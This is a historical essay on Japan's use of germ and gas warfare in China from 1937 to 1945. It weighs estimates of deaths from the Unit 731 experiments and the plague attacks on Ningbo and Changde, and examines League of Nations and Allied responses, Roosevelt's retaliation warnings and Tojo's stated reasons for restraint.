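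Much of the direct testimony comes from the Khabarovsk trial of December 1949, in which the Soviet Union convicted twelve Japanese servicemen over germ warfare. The Japanese broadcaster NHK found 22 hours of sound recordings of the trial in Moscow and used them in a documentary. Its Chinese transcript is titled *“731部队”的真相* (2017). In one recording, the Kwantung Army's former medical chief calls offensive germ research and human experiments the secret of secrets. In another, a military policeman who served with the unit describes five Chinese men after a frostbite experiment. Three had lost their blackened fingers, and the other two had only bone left.

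According to Suenaga's article *生理学者横山正松と戦争（上）*, in a Japanese physiology journal, medical people outside the army knew about the experiments fairly well at the time. Yoshimura Hisato, who ran the frostbite experiments, later published some of the results in the *Japanese Journal of Physiology*. His subjects included Chinese labourers, Chinese children and a three-day-old baby.

Johnson (2021) argues from the Khabarovsk testimony that the experiments were scientifically rigorous, though historians have tended to describe them as crude. Johnson's view is plausible for the laboratory, where the doctors controlled the conditions, including when a prisoner died. They could not control conditions in a city, and their results there were far less impressive.

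Estimates of how many people the experiments killed differ by more than a factor of ten. Tsuneishi compiled the lowest, 850, from a December 1947 report by two American investigators, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor, and from a list of specimens that a Unit 731 pathologist took back to Japan in July 1943. Plague accounts for 246 of the bodies, cholera for 135 and epidemic haemorrhagic fever for 101.

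The total of 850 is certainly too low, because the list stops two years before the surrender and leaves out people who died in germ bomb tests at the unit's outdoor site. But the experiments probably did not kill 96 of the people on the list, of whom 66 were plague victims from the Changchun epidemic and 30 are listed as suicides. Without them, 754 remain.

Most specialists accept an estimate of about 3,000 prisoners killed at Pingfan up to 1945. Kawashima Kiyoshi, a former division head, testified at the Khabarovsk trial that Unit 731 had killed at least that many since 1940. He was estimating from memory in Soviet captivity, but he knew the unit from the inside. The historian Sheldon Harris, in *Factories of Death*, arrived at 10,000 or more by including the army's other germ-warfare establishments. Tsuneishi agrees that all the units experimented on people, but says only Unit 731 and the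 Nanjing unit did so systematically. For Harris to be right, the other establishments must together have killed at least twice as many prisoners as Pingfan. This is possible, but the surviving evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for 3,000 deaths at Pingfan.

### A river on the Mongolian border, 1939

The first field attack targeted Soviet troops rather than China. In the summer of 1939 the Kwantung Army fought Soviet and Mongolian forces at Nomonhan, on the border between Manchuria and Mongolia, and lost. In August, towards the end of the fighting, Ishii's men contaminated a river from which Soviet troops drew their water.

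Nobody knows how many Soviet soldiers fell ill, and Tsuneishi thinks there were few. Ishii's group knew that the method was unlikely to work, so Tsuneishi believes they wanted the experience of trying it in combat. The only death he can point to is that of a Japanese soldier who spilled some of the contaminated water on himself and died of typhoid in an army hospital at Hailar.

Historians know of the attack on Soviet troops mainly from the recollections of former members of Ishii's unit, which is weaker evidence than they have for the attacks on Chinese cities. The attack also complicates the view that Japan used banned weapons only against the weak, because the Soviet Union had gas, aircraft and an army that was winning the battle. But Ishii's men could take the risk because the attack was tiny and the Soviet army would probably never notice it. A commander whose men catch typhoid on a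 summer campaign has no particular reason to blame the enemy.

### Ningbo, October 1940

In 1940 Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai, was still under Chinese control. On 27 October Japanese aircraft dropped grain and plague-infected fleas on the city center. The first victim died on 30 October. By 2 November the authorities knew they had an epidemic and sealed off the area, and hospital doctors soon identified the disease as plague. The quarantine worked, and the last two victims died on 2 December.

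Ningbo's newspapers did not at first connect the plague with the aircraft. Zhou (2020) read the city's two main papers day by day for *1940 年宁波鼠疫“敌机散毒”考*, a study of how the plague reached the city. In October the papers reported air raids and propaganda leaflets. Their first article about a germ attack, on 29 November, concerned Jinhua, another city in Zhejiang province. They did not suggest until 3 December that aircraft had also brought the plague to Ningbo.

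Zhou also found that on 5 October two aircraft had circled the city and left lingering white smoke, and argues that this was an earlier flea attack. Smoke behind an aircraft is weak evidence on its own, and nobody fell ill until more than three weeks later. Zhou accepts that the first attempt may have failed and that the raid of 27 October may have caused the epidemic.

The Japanese records are much stronger evidence. Imoto Kumao, an operations officer then serving in Nanjing, kept a work diary, and Yoshimi Yoshiaki and Iko Toshiya published extracts from it in 1993. On 10 September 1940 Imoto noted a discussion of Ningbo and the inland city of Quzhou as possible targets. On 7 October he wrote that there had been six attacks so far and that spies would find out the results. On 25 November Sugiyama Hajime, chief of the Army General Staff, ordered the trials to end that month and demanded strict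 secrecy. Even in this order, as Zhou quotes it, he called them trials of special gas bombs.

In 2011 the researcher Nasu Shigeo found a set of wartime papers by Kaneko Jun'ichi, an army doctor, in Japan's National Diet Library. One of them, dated 14 December 1943, sets out a rough method for calculating the effects of plague attacks and includes a table of earlier trials. For Ningbo on 27 October 1940, Kaneko recorded 104 deaths from first infections and 1,450 from second infections, which spread from the first.

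The Khabarovsk defendants had described the same attack in 1949. Karasawa Tomio recalled that a major had come back with a Chinese newspaper reporting plague around Ningbo. Nishi Toshihide remembered the unit's film of the expedition, in which the title "results" introduced shots of Chinese health workers disinfecting streets. Wilson (2016), in *Historical reconstruction of the community response, and related epidemiology*, warns that nobody may ever settle whether the Soviets coerced such testimony, and that the captured men had supported the operation without carrying it out. These problems matter less because documents that Imoto and Kaneko wrote during the war for the army's own use agree with the testimony about the place, the weapon and the outcome.

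The counts of the dead at Ningbo are unusually close to each other, with one exception.

| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Chen Wanli, provincial health director, 10 December 1940 | 67 |
| Wilson, 2016 | 74 |
| Ningbo newspaper, up to 28 November 1940 | 93 |
| Nationalist health authorities | 97 |
| Kaneko, first infections only | 104 |
| Two Ningbo researchers, listing victims by name, 1994 | 106 |
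| Kaneko, first and second infections | 1,554 |

Wilson's team later raised its count to 112 deaths among 165 cases. The list of names is the best of these counts because anyone can check it, and Tsuneishi also thinks it is the best. Kaneko's figure of 104 supports it but may not be independent, because the Japanese were reading the Ningbo newspapers.

Some later references give 1,554 as the number killed at Ningbo, which is the sum of Kaneko's two figures, 104 and 1,450. Nothing in the local records matches the larger figure, and they show that the quarantine stopped the outbreak within five weeks. People may have died uncounted in the countryside, but Kaneko's paper is about how to estimate the effects of an attack, so 1,450 looks more like a calculated number than an observed one.

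### The argument among Chinese doctors

Ningbo was one of three Zhejiang cities attacked that autumn. At Quzhou, plague appeared about a month after aircraft dropped grain and fleas in early October. At Jinhua, on 28 November, aircraft scattered small granules in which a laboratory found what appeared to be plague bacteria, but nobody there caught the disease. Chen Wanli, the province's health director, inferred from the Jinhua attack that the enemy must have caused the outbreaks at Ningbo and Quzhou.

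China's own experts were not convinced. Robert Pollitzer, a League of Nations plague specialist working with the Chinese health service, said that examination under a microscope was not proof and doubted that the method could succeed. Rong Qirong, who headed epidemic prevention in the national health administration, inspected both cities in January 1941 and reported that the evidence was insufficient. Plague was present elsewhere in the region that year, so a natural outbreak was possible. The basic difficulty, as Chen Fangzhi pointed out in a medical journal, was that investigators had found the germ where there was no epidemic but not where there was one.

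These men were right to be sceptical, given the evidence they had. They changed their minds after an attack on Changde, a city in Hunan province, on the morning of 4 November 1941. By then Chinese health workers knew what to look for. Pollitzer went to Changde and accepted that the plague there had come from aircraft, and investigators reached the same conclusion in a report dated 12 December 1941. Rong agreed, and reversed his finding on Ningbo and Quzhou because the circumstances there were so similar.

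Estimates of deaths at Changde vary far more than those for Ningbo. Tsuneishi says the Chinese kept casualties in single figures. Asia Business Daily's *Testimony of 731 Unit Boy Member Shinozuka Yoshio*, a Korean news feature, gives 100 deaths. A local committee that interviewed families from the 1990s onwards put the total at more than 7,600. The smallest figure fits what doctors could confirm in the city during the first weeks, but it misses deaths that no doctor saw. The committee also counted people who, according to relatives, died of plague in the surrounding villages over the following months, so its total depends on memories of symptoms from half a century earlier.

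The argument returned in 2020, when the Chinese historian Cao Shuji said in an interview that scholars and wartime officials had constructed the story of Japanese plague attacks out of nationalism. Zhou's article, a reply to Cao, clearly makes the better case on whether the attacks took place, because some of the evidence comes from a Japanese staff officer and a Japanese army doctor, who would not have been motivated by Chinese nationalism. Cao's doubts carry more weight for outbreaks further from the target areas, where historians have to separate deaths caused by the Japanese from those caused by ordinary wartime disease.

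### The Zhejiang campaign, 1942

In the spring of 1942 the Japanese army launched a large offensive in Zhejiang, partly to destroy airfields that American bombers could use. Ishii's units took part, and this time they spread disease, mainly cholera, on the scale of a combat operation. Japanese troops then advanced into areas these units had contaminated.

A Japanese medic captured by American forces at the end of 1944 told his interrogators that casualties had passed 10,000 within a very short time. Most of the sick had cholera, and others had dysentery or plague. At the Nanjing unit's headquarters he had seen statistics showing more than 1,700 dead, but he thought the true number was considerably higher because officers habitually reduced unpleasant figures.

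Almost everything historians know about these Japanese losses comes from this one man. He was in a position to see the figures and had no obvious reason to invent a disaster on his own side. The figure of 1,700 may still include soldiers who would have fallen ill anyway, because cholera and dysentery are common among armies campaigning in summer heat. His statement is good evidence that the attack went badly wrong, but not of exactly how many of the 1,700 died of Japanese germs.

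Nobody made a comparable count of Chinese deaths. Tsuneishi gives no estimate, and the Korean feature's figure of more than 2,000 covers only Quzhou. Civilians in the area drank the same water as the soldiers and had no military hospitals, so at least as many of them probably died.

### How many people the attacks killed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Japan* estimates that germ weapons killed tens of thousands of people in total, and perhaps as many as 200,000. China Daily puts the total at more than 300,000, citing a Chinese government information portal. *731 ブタイ ニ ヨル サイキンセン ト センジ・センゴ イガク* (2013), a Japanese article based on the dissertations of Takahashi and Kaneko, finds that the Japanese army released plague fleas in more than ten areas between 1940 and 1942, killing many people. This is firm evidence of how widespread the attacks were.

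Kaneko's table is the closest thing to an official Japanese total. It covers six plague attacks and lists about 26,000 victims in total, nearly all of them in the column for second infections. For Ningbo, that column's figure is about fourteen times the local count, so the total may be much too high for the attacks it covers. But the table omits cholera and typhoid, and cholera was the main weapon of 1942.

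The totals differ mostly because historians attribute different deaths to the attacks. Plague can spread to local rats and kill people in nearby villages long after the aircraft have gone. Wartime China also had natural epidemics, which spread among hungry people and refugees. Attributing every later outbreak in an attacked district to the Japanese army produces a very large total, while counting only deaths confirmed by a laboratory produces a total of only a few hundred.

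Estimates of the toll also depend on which regions they include. The Federation of American Scientists says there "appears to have been" a massive germ campaign in Yunnan, on the border with Burma, and including Yunnan raises the total considerably. Taken together, the documents and local surveys make a toll in the thousands hard to doubt and one in the tens of thousands plausible. Figures above 100,000 depend on attributing whole regional epidemics to the Japanese army, and the published evidence for that is thin.

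### What the attacks achieved

The attacks gained Japan very little militarily. At Ningbo, the Chinese authorities had to wall off a quarter of the city centre, vaccinate more than 23,000 people and finally burn the infected houses. This was a heavy burden on a poor country at war, but the city did not fall and no army retreated. Tsuneishi calls the raid a military failure, given the risk to the aircraft. Gas was far more useful to the army at Yichang.

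In February 1941 Ishii told the Kwantung Army's medical chief, Kajitsuka Ryuji, that starting an epidemic was "not as easy as some people think". He seems to have given a more favourable account in Tokyo. According to Kawashima's testimony, Ishii returned from there that June and told his division heads that the General Staff had praised their results and wanted the weapon improved. The General Staff could do little to check his claims, because the trials took place in enemy territory and, as Karasawa admitted at Khabarovsk, even the unit could not establish the results exactly. Ishii's film and his Chinese newspaper would have convinced officers who wanted to believe him.

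After the Zhejiang campaign, Tsuneishi writes, the General Staff lost all confidence in germ weapons, and the unit had to look for a method that would not endanger Japanese troops. The League's bacteriologists had foreseen this danger, but Ishii's superiors recognized it only after losing perhaps 1,700 men.

### Why germs were easier to deny than gas

A germ attack is harder to identify than a gas attack. Gas causes casualties within hours where the shells fell, and leaves burns that doctors can recognise and duds that chemists can open. After a germ attack, people fall ill days later with a disease that also occurs naturally, and the aircraft that brought it may be one of dozens that flew over that month. Ningbo newspapers reported at least 27 Japanese incursions in October 1940 alone.

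The physical evidence disappeared quickly. Nobody in Ningbo collected what had fallen on the city, although people later found wheat sprouting there. On 4 December the Zhejiang government passed on a military order to burn at once any leaflets or objects dropped by Japanese aircraft. The order made sense as a health measure, but it destroyed material that an international inquiry would have needed. Chinese experts then honestly recorded their doubts in writing, which further weakened China's case.

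Far fewer people on the Japanese side knew about the germ attacks than about the gas attacks. Whole battalions had fired gas shells and left papers behind, but the germ attacks involved a few aircrews and a unit named for disease prevention. After the war the Soviet Union tried the unit members it had captured, and records of that trial are still coming to light. The Americans gave the scientists immunity in exchange for their data, although the Tokyo Trial's prosecutors had a *Summary Report on the Origin of Plague in Northern Chekiang in 1940* in their files (Chekiang is an older spelling of Zhejiang). A Tokyo court found in 2002 that the army had experimented on prisoners and waged germ warfare. According to Michigan Public, the Japanese government still insists that it has found no evidence that Unit 731 experimented on Chinese prisoners.

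## What other governments knew and did, 1938–1943

Foreign governments had less excuse for ignoring gas attacks than germ attacks, which could pass for ordinary epidemics and which even Chinese doctors doubted at first. China complained about gas in an appeal to the League of Nations in September 1937, ten weeks into the war. According to a newspaper report, *Japan Angered by Appeal to League* (1937), military circles in Tokyo called the appeal "morally worthless" and thought nobody could take the gas charge seriously.

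### Two resolutions at Geneva

On 5 May 1938 China notified the League that Japan was about to use poison gas. Five days later its delegate, Wellington Koo, told the League's Council that the Japanese might use it to break through on the Shandong front. That same month Japanese troops used Red agents and tear gas in the battle for Xuzhou, just south of Shandong.

The Council argued for three hours in secret and adopted a resolution in public on 14 May. In it, the Council recalled that international law condemned the use of toxic gases, warned that using them would meet with "the reprobation of the civilized world", and asked governments to pass on any information they obtained. The Council condemned gas in general and did not find that Japan had used any, though the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer later summarised the resolution as a condemnation of Japan's use of gas. Poland abstained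 on the resolution as a whole, but its delegate accepted the paragraph on gas because it stated a general rule and gave no judgment on specific facts.

A Japanese spokesman denied that Japan had used gas in China or contemplated using it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Use of Poison Gas* (1938). R. A. Butler, a junior minister at the British Foreign Office, had told the House of Commons on 11 May that he had no report confirming that Japan had used gas or meant to, according to Hansard (1938), the record of parliamentary debates. On 16 May a member asked whether the government would warn Japan of the damage to its prestige. Butler replied that Britain's support for the resolution, which accused no one, should make its views clear enough (Hansard, 1938).

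The evidence improved over the summer. China's official news agency released Dr Talbot's report on the gassed soldiers from Matang on 19 July, and ten days later the American embassy told Washington that it saw no reason to question his diagnosis. In late August the Chinese delegation alleged that the Japanese had wiped out two battalions, 1,000 men, with gas near Ruichang, south of the Yangtze. The Japanese War Office denied this too, according to the press report *Alleged Use of Poison Gas*, but conceded that troops might have put up a harmless smoke screen. On 7 September Bucknell, the American consul at Geneva, reported another Chinese note alleging repeated gas attacks from Matang to the drive on Wuhan then under way (*The Consul at Geneva (Bucknell) to the Secretary of State*, 1938).

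That month Britain acquired physical proof when one of its intelligence officers in Hong Kong obtained a canister that Chinese troops had taken from the Japanese near Mahuiling, on the Yangtze front. Chemists in Hong Kong found that it contained 26 ounces of diphenylcyanarsine, a Red agent, mixed with an equal weight of pumice to make it burn slowly. The Council had asked governments in May to provide this kind of information.

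In September, according to the press report *League Council*, Koo proposed that the League send a commission of neutral observers to China to collect facts about gas and the bombing of cities and to watch the fronts. Such a commission would have answered Japan's simplest defence, that all the accusations came from its enemy. Koo also asked states to stop supplying Japan with aircraft and oil.

The Council first invited Japan, which had left the League, to accept a member's obligations for the purpose of settling the dispute. Japan refused on 22 September, which opened the way to sanctions under the League's Covenant. On 30 September the Council declared that members could impose sanctions individually, but that the co-operation needed for joint action was "not yet assured" (League of Nations, 1938). It also invited governments with representatives in China to investigate cases of gas use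 through diplomatic channels, as far as they found this practicable, and to submit reports. It did not create the neutral commission.

Koo accepted the outcome and asked once more for effective measures to deter the use of gas. The Soviet delegate, Maxim Litvinov, said that such a report could neither deter aggressors nor stop aggression, and offered to join collective measures if others would. Joseph Paul-Boncour of France told Koo that he was not the only one disappointed. Butler, speaking for Britain, accepted the text. Early that day, Britain and France had signed the Munich agreement, which handed part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, and neither wanted a confrontation in Asia as well.

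The investigation the Council called for therefore depended on embassies whose governments did not much want to find anything that would oblige them to act. In January 1939 Koo returned to ask for a committee to co-ordinate help for China and pressure on Japan. He said he would settle for a small one of states with interests in the Far East. According to a State Department telegram, the Council put the request off to a later meeting. In May Tokyo issued Directive 452 on Yellow agents. The League's attention gave Japan no reason to expect a penalty, though it may have encouraged the army to hide its use of gas. That would fit Matsuno's view that the army chose remote Shanxi for the first trials.

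### The American file of November 1941

The United States was not a member of the League, and its embassies and attachés collected their own evidence. On 15 November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, Brigadier General Sherman Miles, the acting head of army intelligence, compiled this evidence in a confidential file, I.B. 152-A. He assessed six cases. Yoshimi Yoshiaki found the file in the US National Archives after its declassification in 1984, and Wakabayashi later published it in full.

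| Case | Evidence | Miles's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai front, autumn 1937 | Certificate from hospital doctors; visiting naval doctors unsure | Difficult to tell |
| Anqing, June 1938 | Captured Japanese orders, which China filed with the League | Reported without comment |
| Matang, July 1938 | Talbot's examination of 19 soldiers | Well authenticated, apparently mustard |
| Mahuiling, September 1938 | Canister analysed in Hong Kong | Sneezing and lung-irritant smoke |
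| Fujian, July 1941 | American missionary's letter | Probably a mustard type |
| Yichang, October 1941 | Jack Belden's report from the front | Essentially accurate; chemists concluded lewisite |

Miles concluded that there seemed to be no question that Japan had used gas, as an experiment, for training, or to rescue units in extreme danger, but he was much less sure how often. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Gas Attacks* (1941) reported that on 21 October the Chinese Military Council had claimed 876 gas attacks between the start of the war and June 1941. Miles wrote that he had no way to check such a figure and that most Chinese reports had little or no confirmation.

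His caution was fair, since he had evidence for six cases and China claimed hundreds. But China's claim looks reasonable compared with the Nationalist government's later total of 1,312 for the whole war.

Miles's larger mistake was to think that Japan used gas only now and then. The high command in Tokyo had approved Red agents for major campaigns since 1938. Wakabayashi calls the American grasp of Japanese gas warfare surprisingly accurate, which is true of the incidents but less true of the policy behind them.

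The file ends with Miles's forecast that the Japanese would "undoubtedly use gas whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable". Three weeks earlier, China's Military Council had also predicted more gas attacks. Wakabayashi thinks events proved Miles right, but the escalation he cites happened in spring 1938, more than three years before Miles wrote. Miles understood the motive better than the timing. He expected Japanese commanders to base their decisions on advantage, regardless of law, which implies they would hold back only where gas was likely to do them more harm than good.

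Sixteen offices and officers received copies, including the president, the secretary of war, the chief of staff and the State Department. Miles recommended no action to any of them. The Chemical Warfare Service had already asked army intelligence how long the gas at Yichang had lingered, what protection the Chinese had used and whether China was preparing to retaliate. Army intelligence could add only a summary of Belden's account. Evidence also reached Washington slowly. The missionary in Fujian wrote his letter on 30 July but did not send it to the nearest consulates because he thought that unsafe. The embassy forwarded it to Washington five weeks later.

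The British Foreign Office was no quicker to respond. On 23 October 1941 a minister, Richard Law, told the Commons that officials were investigating reports of gas at Yichang (Hansard, 1941). Asked whether this would affect arms supplies to China, he said only that Britain was doing all it could to help China remain independent.

### Roosevelt's warning

After Pearl Harbor the United States and Britain were China's allies. The Dominion's *Japanese Poison Gas* (1942) carried a January 1942 Chinese communiqué that accused the Japanese of using gas before a retreat in northern Jiangxi. Yet the first Allied guarantee against gas went to the Soviet Union. After Stalin warned that Germany was preparing to use gas, Churchill declared on 10 May 1942 that Britain would treat an unprovoked gas attack on the Soviet Union "exactly as if it were used against ourselves". *Pressing at the Limits*, a history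 of a wartime Jewish campaign over gas policy, quotes the declaration.

Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that T. V. Soong, the Chinese foreign minister, handed him a telegram from the Chinese government. It reported that Japanese troops had fired gas shells at Jiande and Jinhua in eastern Zhejiang and dropped gas bombs on Jiande. China wanted Washington to threaten retaliation in the "sternest tones", as Churchill had done. Welles replied that only the president, as commander-in-chief, could decide this.

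The president agreed to the request. In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, Roosevelt (1942) said he had authoritative reports of Japanese gas attacks in various parts of China. He warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other of the United Nations (the wartime allies), his government would treat it as an attack on the United States and answer with "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

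Roosevelt's threat was a case of extended deterrence, in which one state threatens to punish an attack on another as if it had itself been attacked. The Geneva Protocol depended on retaliation, and Roosevelt was offering to retaliate on China's behalf even though the United States had not ratified the protocol.

Roosevelt's threat was weaker than Churchill's in that a breach would be harder to recognize. Germany had not yet crossed Churchill's line, so a single German gas shell would have been an obvious breach. Japan had already been using gas for almost five years, and Roosevelt set no date after which further attacks would count and no scale below which he would ignore them. To tell whether Japan was persisting, someone would have had to count its attacks in China, which Miles had found impossible.

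Roosevelt spoke of "poisonous or noxious gases", which on any ordinary reading includes Red agents, whatever Japanese officers claimed about them. He did not mention germs, although the subject had reached Washington that year. The index to the State Department's 1942 correspondence with China lists Chinese charges of bacteriological warfare. Ishii's units were taking part in the same Japanese offensive in Zhejiang, the province that had prompted Soong's visit.

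The warning was popular in the United States. The Chemical Warfare Service's *Chemical Warfare Bulletin* (1942) reported that this warning and Churchill's set off a flood of newspaper editorials. In response, a Chinese spokesman said that Japan had made 800 gas attacks and that China had captured unexploded shells and official instructions for using gas, according to the Evening Post's *Critical Time Ahead* (1942). His figure was lower than the one China had announced eight months before, which suggests that Chinese officials were loose with these totals in public.

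### Koo's appeal in London

China tried again in July 1942, when Koo, by then ambassador to Britain, submitted papers on Japanese gas warfare to the Pacific War Council in London, where the governments fighting Japan consulted one another. The Japanese scholar Takemae Eiji later found copies in Canadian archives. The papers repeated the accusations in the American file but supported them with much more detail. According to Wakabayashi, Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand all ignored the appeal.

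The American response is the hardest to understand, since Roosevelt had promised retaliation a month earlier and Koo was giving his allies the best dossier yet. A partial excuse is that Koo's papers overlapped with a file from November 1941, so much of what they described must have happened before the warning, and an American delegate could have thought Roosevelt had already dealt with it. Even so, none of the five governments used the occasion to set up a way to check whether the attacks had stopped.

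Churchill closed the conference by predicting that Japan would probably soon attack the Soviet Union. Takemae infers that Churchill may have hoped the Japanese would use on Soviet troops what they had learned in China, but he concedes that the evidence is not conclusive. The idea is also implausible, because in the summer of 1942 Britain depended on the Soviet army to hold the Germans, and Churchill had publicly promised in May to defend that army against German gas.

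### The second statement, June 1943

Roosevelt spoke about gas again on 8 June 1943. He cited growing evidence that the Axis powers were preparing to use it, and repeated that he would treat an attack on any of the United Nations as an attack on the United States. The New Zealand press report *Gas Warfare* quotes his promise of "full and swift retaliation in kind".

The new statement covered more enemies but was less useful to China. In 1942 Roosevelt had accused Japan of using gas. In 1943 he addressed enemies "contemplating" its use and said the United States would never use gas unless an enemy used it first, though by his own earlier account Japan had already used it many times. A Japanese staff officer who compared the two statements could reasonably have concluded that Washington did not count gas in China as a first use.

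The Office of the Chief Chemical Officer later wrote that Roosevelt's combination of a warning and a promise had "undoubtedly" given the Japanese great comfort. The word "undoubtedly" suggests that the investigators inferred this rather than heard it from a witness. The inference is plausible for Japan's war with America, so Roosevelt's statement may have reassured Tokyo more than it deterred it.

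### Did the warning work?

The simplest test is to compare Japanese gas use before and after June 1942. The Chinese totals allow only a rough comparison, because they divide at June 1941. If 876 attacks took place in the 48 months to June 1941, the average was about 18 a month. The Nationalist total of 1,312 then leaves 436 for the remaining 50 months of the war, or about 9 a month, which would be half the earlier rate.

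Roosevelt deserves little credit for that decline. The two totals are split a year before his June 1942 warning, because nobody published a comparable count split at that date. They also come from different compilations, which may not have used the same counting rules. Japan also mounted fewer large offensives in China in the middle years of the war. Both totals combine all gases, so they could hide an important change, such as commanders giving up Yellow agents while still using Red ones.

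Gas use continued. In April 1944, as Japan opened its largest offensive of the war in China, the Chinese news agency accused its troops of using gas north-west of Zhengzhou, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Alleged Japanese Use of Gas* (1944). Documents that China gave the American investigators alleged attacks up to 8 May 1945. Accusations from one side prove little on their own, but these fit Hata's and Tojo's testimony that the policy on Red agents and tear gas ran until at least late 1944. That testimony is more credible because the two men would have looked better if they had said that Japan stopped when Roosevelt spoke. The investigators concluded that Tokyo saw no need to change the policy after war with the Western powers began.

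One Japanese decision does fit the date of Roosevelt's warning. In 1942, when the gas school stopped its offensive training, the army also disbanded most of its offensive gas units or gave them other work. School officials attributed the change to the emperor's fear of unauthorized gas attacks. Roosevelt's warning may have contributed to that fear, but so would the outbreak of war with two powers that could gas Japanese cities, and no witness mentioned the warning as a cause. The warning may have led Tokyo to control lethal gas more tightly, but it did not end gas warfare in China.

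### Could the United States have carried out the threat?

In June 1942 the United States could hardly have retaliated with gas. Japan had just conquered Burma and cut the last road into China, so American supplies had to come by air over the Himalayas. The United States had no secure bomber base within reach of Japan, and Japanese troops were overrunning the Zhejiang airfields that might have served as one. American planes could have dropped gas on Japanese troops in China, but those troops were living among Chinese civilians who had no gas masks.

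By the end of 1944 these obstacles were largely gone. American bombers were reaching Japan, and American factories had produced far more gas than Japanese ones. According to Hata and Tojo, the China policy did not end before then, so for at least some months the United States could have punished the practice, as it had publicly promised, but it never did.

Washington also did not decide these matters alone. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, a historical article, rejects the common view that American policy was simply automatic retaliation. The government sometimes acted against its declared policy, and its decisions reflected the needs of the alliance. Britain lay within range of German aircraft, and an American gas attack in Asia might have led Germany to use gas in Europe. A president who had to consider Britain's safety before retaliating for gas attacks in China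 was likely to need a much bigger provocation than Red shells in Henan.

### Why the Allies did so little

Wakabayashi asks why the Allies stayed silent about gas in China during the war. Roosevelt did accuse Japan in public, but only once and late, and he did not follow it up.

Doubt about the evidence explains other governments' response best in the first year. In 1937 China's evidence left the visiting naval doctors unsure. By September 1938 Britain had a canister and a laboratory report, by November 1941 American army intelligence considered the matter settled, and by June 1942 President Roosevelt was vouching for the reports. After that, governments could doubt how many attacks there had been, but not that attacks had happened.

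The priority given to Europe explains more, including the League's refusal to organise sanctions in the week of Munich and the general shortages in China after 1941, when Britain and the United States had agreed to defeat Germany first. It does not explain why Washington made so little of the evidence before Pearl Harbor, when publicity would have required no sacrifice. As Wakabayashi points out, the American government was then using Japanese aggression to justify trade sanctions, and American newspapers were attacking other Japanese atrocities. Publicising the gas attacks would have served both purposes. Perhaps officials hesitated because the Senate had never accepted the ban.

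Fear of starting a gas war best explains why the Allies became quieter about gas after June 1942, just when their evidence was strongest. Once Roosevelt had threatened to retaliate, each confirmed attack would have forced him either to carry out the threat, with consequences he could not control, or to show that he had been bluffing. Officials who understood this had a good reason not to look too closely at Koo's papers. This explanation is an inference from how they behaved.

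Wakabayashi also sees a remarkable lack of concern for China in the American file. Its dry prose is weak evidence for this, since intelligence officers write that way about everything, and he makes some allowance for it. Churchill's guarantee to the Soviet Union is better evidence. He gave it after a warning that Germany might use gas, whereas China waited almost five years after the first attacks for a comparable one, the last six months as an ally. Fear of escalation cannot explain the difference, because threatening Germany was riskier for Britain than threatening Japan. Churchill needed to keep gas from breaking the Soviet army, which was holding down most of the German army, whereas he and Roosevelt could accept a Chinese defeat at Yichang.

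## Why Japan did not use gas or germs on American and British forces, 1941–1945

Roosevelt's warnings did not end Japan's gas attacks in China. American and British forces had their own gas weapons, and Japan almost never used gas against them, even after it began to lose the war.

The fullest account of this decision comes from the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, though all the officers its investigators questioned feared prosecution as war criminals. The investigators still rated Tojo's evidence as generally reliable because nobody had been closer to the decisions. He was war minister from July 1940 to July 1944, prime minister for most of that time, and chief of the Army General Staff in his last five months in office. He probably knew the truth, but he had a motive to hide it because he faced a trial for his life. His account is most credible where wartime documents support it.

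### Orders to hold back, 1941–1942

Sugiyama Hajime, the army's chief of staff, barred gas from southern Indochina in July 1941, five months before Japan went to war with the Western powers. Bix, in a passage excerpted on Far Outliers, presumes that the emperor and the high command did not want gas used against Western nations that could retaliate in kind. The army's continued use of gas in China, including at Yichang three months after the order, supports him. But the army had little use for gas in southern Indochina, because the French let its troops in and there was almost nobody to fight.

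When Japan attacked the Western powers in December 1941, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas against them. The American investigators thought Japan's early victories had made gas unnecessary. Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies all fell within six months, so commanders were under no pressure to break the order.

The Japanese army thought its new enemies might use gas. The U.S. War Department's *Japanese Toxic Smoke Candles* (1942) cites a Japanese manual for the Southwest Pacific that discussed possible British use. Yet Japan sent little gas equipment with the armies that fought the Americans. Most of the equipment stayed in China or with the forces that might have to fight the Soviet Union, according to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological weapons by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The army's gas school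 stopped offensive training in 1942, and by 1943 the army had almost stopped gas training altogether.

### Tojo's refusal, 1944

Early in 1944 Japan offered to refrain from using gas if the United States did the same. The State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* lists a letter of 15 February from Archbishop Cicognani, the pope's delegate in Washington, and an American reply of 30 March. SIPRI thinks Tokyo was reacting less to Roosevelt's warnings than to speculation in a *New York Times* article that the Americans might start using gas in the increasingly brutal Pacific war.

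Japan's statement also denied that it had ever used gas. In the wording SIPRI quotes, the promise had no geographical limit and applied as long as the troops of the "United Nations", who included the Chinese, also refrained. Yet in June 1944 Japanese troops used blister agents near Hengyang, in southern China, and two American officers inspected the casualties. Either Japan broke its promise within four months, or the promise did not cover China and Japan was offering to respect the ban only towards enemies who could punish a breach.

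That same month American forces landed in the Mariana Islands, from which their bombers would be able to reach most of Japan's cities. The Japanese army and navy both expected the battle to be decisive, and the General Staff asked to use gas. Tojo later said that he expressly forbade it. He was also chief of the General Staff at the time, so he was overruling his own subordinates. He added that Sugiyama, who succeeded him as war minister in July, had supported him. Sugiyama could not confirm this because he had shot himself in September 1945.

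Tojo gave the Americans three reasons for refusing to use these weapons. He said that Japan was bound by international law and its treaties, that its factories could never match American gas production, and that its crowded islands were vulnerable to retaliation from the air.

The legal reason is the hardest to believe. Japan had ratified only one gas treaty, which China had joined and the United States had not, so treaties would have protected Chinese soldiers better than American ones, at least until December 1941. Tojo had confirmed the policy of using Red agents and tear gas in China. He may have believed, like his officers, that these were not poison gases and that he was therefore obeying the law, but that would not excuse the use of blister agents at Hengyang. He was also awaiting trial, which gave him a motive for mentioning the law.

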